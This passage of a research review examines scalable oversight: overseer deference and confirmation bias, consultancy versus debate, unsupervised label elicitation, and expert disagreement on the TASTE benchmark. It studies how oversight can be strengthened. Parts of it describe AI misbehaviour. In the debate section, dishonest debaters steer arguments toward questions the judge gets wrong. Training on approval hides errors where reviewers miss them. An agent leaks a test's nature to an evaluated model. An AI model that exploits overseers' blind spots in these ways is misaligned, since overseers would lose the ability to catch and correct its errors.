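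Sorting cases by who was right fairly measures how overseers respond to right and wrong answers, but it would bias a measure of calibration. Step 7 therefore sorts only by answers and confidence. With this method, overseers side with the model in 200 of the 300 contradictions and are right in 150 of those 200 (75%). They keep their own answer in the other 100 and are right in 70 (70%). If they finish every case 90% confident, they are overconfident by 15 points when they switch and by 20 points when they keep their own answer.

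### Confirmation bias

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, an early success for scalable oversight, people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and unaided people. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested that this may have happened because participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

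A person who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer can outscore the model without assessing its reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and would otherwise guess, while the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. By deferring whenever they don't know, they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, nine percentage points more than the model. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the same strategy only matches the model's accuracy, and the person catches none of its mistakes.

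The conversations fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, where participants couldn't know the answers in advance because they had no time to read the stories. But people probably also send more messages on difficult questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the messages helped. And since participants beat the chatbot on the stories too, deference can't explain the whole result.

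An evaluator can check for this strategy by calculating discernment separately for overseers who were sure of their initial answer and those who weren't. If discernment appears only among overseers who were already sure, it probably comes from what they knew beforehand.

In the first of two experiments of their own, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so they must have been wrong more than half the time when they overruled it. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

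In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of the two options was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

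Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so always accepting its answer would have been at least as accurate as researching each question for 20 minutes. Specialists judged that only 39% of the guiding questions on GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Participants with the guidance moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the other group did when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong.

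In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when people read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The first rise is reasonable, since they knew the model was usually right. The second is harder to justify. Suppose research turns up support for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding support should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and finding none should multiply them by 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. Over many wrong answers, the average change in log-odds is

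0.6 × log 1.33 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = −0.10.

If people weigh the evidence correctly, the average change is never positive for wrong answers, whatever the two percentages. But if they count support for the answer and treat a lack of support as neutral, the second term disappears and the average change is +0.17. Several participants seem to have made an even stronger version of this mistake. They wrote that they had become more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the AI.

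The experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias caused the second rise. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the evidence online may have been misleading for some of them. Participants may also have given its answer too little weight at first and corrected for this later. A group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would have helped separate these explanations. The research still had some value, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than its right ones.

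### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the overseer, called the judge, decides whether to accept it. Researchers often use consultancy as the baseline for debate, in which two models argue for different answers. They usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50% on two-option questions. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it thinks is right, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers scores 75%. Debate judges who score 70% would then do 20 points better than a judge who always defers to an assigned consultant, but five points worse than one who always defers to an open consultant.

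Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as the baseline because it resembles how people normally use AI. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried letting the models change their minds. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then judged the transcript. The average accuracies over all combinations of judges, models and question sets were:

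| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the more accurate model of the pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but it didn't beat deferring to the better model, although a judge would need to know which model was better to do that. GPT-4o-mini contributed very little as the judge. It accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often those answers were correct. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution no longer beat debate.

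Discussion could also replace right answers with wrong ones. On one set of very hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4 initially answered 63.6% correctly and GPT-4o 36.4%. After the models discussed their disagreements, the judges were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when the judges read separate arguments. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. It is worse for the judge than an open disagreement because the judge no longer sees a contradiction that might have prompted a closer look. The guarantee that conversations improve accuracy requires conversation calibration, which nobody enforced here.

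Jiang and colleagues attribute the traps partly to poor calibration. Among models that kept or moved to the right answer, the average squared error of their confidence was about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 among those that kept or moved to a wrong one. But this comparison groups cases by whether the final answer was right, so even a calibrated model would have a large error on its wrong answers. They counted "high" confidence as 75%. A model that always reported high confidence and was right 75% of the time would be calibrated, yet its squared error would be 0.06 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones.

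A fairer calculation from the published figures does show miscalibration, which the original comparison could not. GLM-4.6, one of the four models, scored about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, which implies an average confidence of about 74%. It was right after 58.5% of its decisions to keep or change an answer, so it was overconfident by about 15 points, assuming "high" means 75%.

### Methods that avoid human labels

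Developers could avoid copying an overseer's mistakes by not training on the overseer's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α × Σ log P(each label, given all the others) − number of inconsistencies.

The first term, weighted by α, favours labels that follow a single concept the model has learned. The second term rules out labels that break simple logical rules, such as calling two different answers to a sum correct. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, fixes any inconsistencies, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

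One test used a task at which models are much better than people. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on the human annotators' judgment. The method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on the true labels, while five human annotators reached 60%.

The annotators were wrong on 40% of pairs and the model on 20%, which limits how often the model could have been wrong when it contradicted them. If the model and the annotators never made the same mistake, they disagreed on 60% of pairs, and the model was right on two thirds of those. Any overlap in their mistakes would raise that share, so two thirds is the minimum. This bound is approximate because the human figure comes from only 100 pairs, and it does not show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

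The method can find only concepts already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing it on a deliberately arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. More worryingly, the most prominent concept in the data may be what people believe.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a range of methods that use either no labels or labels only for easier tasks. The models had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two. This cue should have had no effect, because the solution was chosen at random, but most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for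 most methods, and a change of tense by less than two.

A second test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no right answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variance in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean that scores were equally spread for both. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well, so an extreme score gave little indication that a question had a right answer.

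The methods also performed poorly when mistakes were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. That method, trained on labelled examples of an easier task, reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one. Combining methods helped in only some tests.

Canavan and colleagues used older Llama models without step-by-step reasoning, and they replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a procedure that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels elsewhere, so their results don't show that the original method would fail in the same way on a current model. But they show why success on ordinary benchmarks isn't enough. Without independent ground truth, a developer can't tell whether a method has found the right answer or the answer that people agree with,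 and a failure may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

### Errors that debaters and training can find

In debate and other methods that split up a problem, people judge only small parts of it, but they can be predictably wrong about those too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists causes such as limited attention and cognitive biases. It also cites earlier trials with people in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

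Debate can tolerate a small share of human errors only if the debaters can't predict where the errors are. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and each debate ends with one question to the judge. If the errors are unpredictable, about 1% of debates go wrong, and asking the judge several related questions reduces the risk further. But a dishonest debater who knows which questions the judge gets wrong can steer the debate towards them. If this makes those questions 50 times as common at the end of debates, half of all debates go wrong.

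One proposed protocol allows for such errors by letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a limited share of questions, such as 1%. The claim then stands only if the argument for it would survive any set of mistakes of that size. As a result, a true claim that depends on a few specialised questions could lose. The protocol also does not specify which questions the 1% refers to, and a limit that holds for the questions people normally answer may not hold for the unusual ones that trained debaters ask.

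Evaluators can observe the questions that debates end on. They should have experts check the judge's answers to a random sample of those questions, and repeat the check after further training, because the debaters may have found new weaknesses in the judge.

Training on human approval can have a similar effect even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. For example, suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers reject 150 of those and approve 50. After training, only 80 answers are wrong, but reviewers reject eight of those and approve 72. The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 92%, but the number of mistakes that get past reviewers has risen by 44%. A test of the oversight method run before this training would therefore overstate how well it works afterwards.

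Bowkis and colleagues add that some AI mistakes may be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Their example is a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model being evaluated that this is a test.

Overseers may also approve each of several pieces of research and still reach a false conclusion because the pieces share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of failing to detect that a model is dangerous. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that would make every one of them fail, the chance that all ten fail is at least one in twenty. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for such connections. Evaluators therefore need to test both individual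 judgments and the conclusions that combine them.

### When a strong model contradicts experts

When a model disagrees with human experts, it is hard to tell which is wrong without an independent ground truth, as results on TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, illustrate. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, picked the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, and all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that two other new models also scored near chance. These models are much more capable than those that did well on many older benchmarks, so either they or the experts judge research badly.

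The figure of 77% for agreement between experts can't settle this without an assumption about their errors. Suppose all the experts are equally likely to be right, and their errors are independent of one another and of the model's. Then the chance r that a label is right satisfies

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77,

which gives r = 87%. Fable 5's agreement rate of 60% then implies that it picks the better proposal 64% of the time and is right in only 21% of its contradictions. But if the experts share a mistaken idea of what makes research valuable, they can agree 77% of the time and still often be wrong. The same two agreement rates are compatible with a model that is right in every contradiction.

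Baig and colleagues found signs that the models caused many of the contradictions. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An evaluator can therefore discard some contradictions without knowing the truth, starting with those that disappear when the order of the proposals is reversed.

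The labels also have weaknesses. The ten experts had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and they initially had about six minutes per proposal. Without the discussions and the selection of strongly held preferences, other researchers agreed with the experts only 53% of the time.

A model with no information about the experts' preferences would score about 50%. One that reliably scored lower would have to be responding to something the experts cared about, but in the opposite direction, because of either a bias or an insight. With 92 pairs, however, guessing produces scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so a score slightly below 50% could be due to chance. The real range is probably wider, since many pairs share a proposal.

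*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments to solve a given research problem, and scored the models by the results instead of by expert opinion. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, though the error range is 1.15 to 4.37. This shows that a model can have better research judgment than experts on some tasks, but the TASTE labels could still be right, because planning experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which safety problem to work on.

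*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research that models propose with what human researchers went on to publish. It treats a mismatch as a difference in choice, not necessarily in quality. But experts who didn't know who had written each proposal judged the AI proposals that matched no human work to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that matched no AI proposal. That counts against the idea that models simply find opportunities people miss, although the evidence is again human opinion.

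A better test would be to carry out both proposals in a random sample of the pairs where a strong model contradicts the experts, though someone would still have to judge which result mattered more for safety. Until that evidence exists, a contradiction is a reason to examine the pair again, but the model's stated confidence shouldn't decide between the proposals.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

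Developers most need scalable oversight on tasks where nobody can check the result, so they have to test it on tasks with checkable results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can directly measure how well skill at predicting results transfers to designing experiments unless they can evaluate the experiments the model designs.

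One response is to delegate only work that can be checked. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that searched for ways to correct specific alignment failures, using an objective benchmark to measure whether each fix worked. This protects against reviewers who approve bad work, but it still relies on judgment in choosing the benchmark. Anthropic acknowledged that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it had not tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

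Failures on checkable tasks are stronger evidence than successes about how oversight will work on tasks that can't be checked. If overseers miss a model's mistakes when they could find the contrary evidence online, they will probably also miss mistakes when there is no such evidence. But success in mathematics may not extend to questions of judgment. Models can learn how often they are right at mathematics because training can reward them for the true answer, while on questions of judgment, training may have rewarded them for answers people approved of. Confidence could then mean different things in mathematics and research strategy, even if the model expresses it in the same words.

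Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for tasks that people can't check. One is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research that people finished after the model's training data ended. The model must then make difficult judgments, but the outcomes are already known. Completed research covers more realistic decisions, but only on questions that people managed to answer.

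Evaluators can also measure transfer between checkable subjects. They hide the truth in one subject while developing the oversight method and fitting any correction to the model's confidence, then reveal it and measure the signed gap in contradictions. They repeat this with a different hidden subject each time. Suppose the gaps in five subjects are −5, −8, −20, −2 and −15 points. The average is 10 points of overconfidence, but the standard deviation is 7.4 points. A 95% prediction interval for a sixth subject is

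−10 ± 2.78 × 7.4 × √(1 + 1/5),

or from about −32 to +12 points. Five subjects can't even establish whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident in the next one. The interval also assumes that the new subject resembles the others as much as they resemble one another, which is doubtful if the new subject is one where nobody can check the answers.

More subjects would narrow the interval, but subjects that vary in difficulty for the overseer would better test that assumption. If the model's overconfidence when contradicting overseers grows as their unaided accuracy falls, the average over easier subjects will understate the problem on tasks that overseers can't judge at all.
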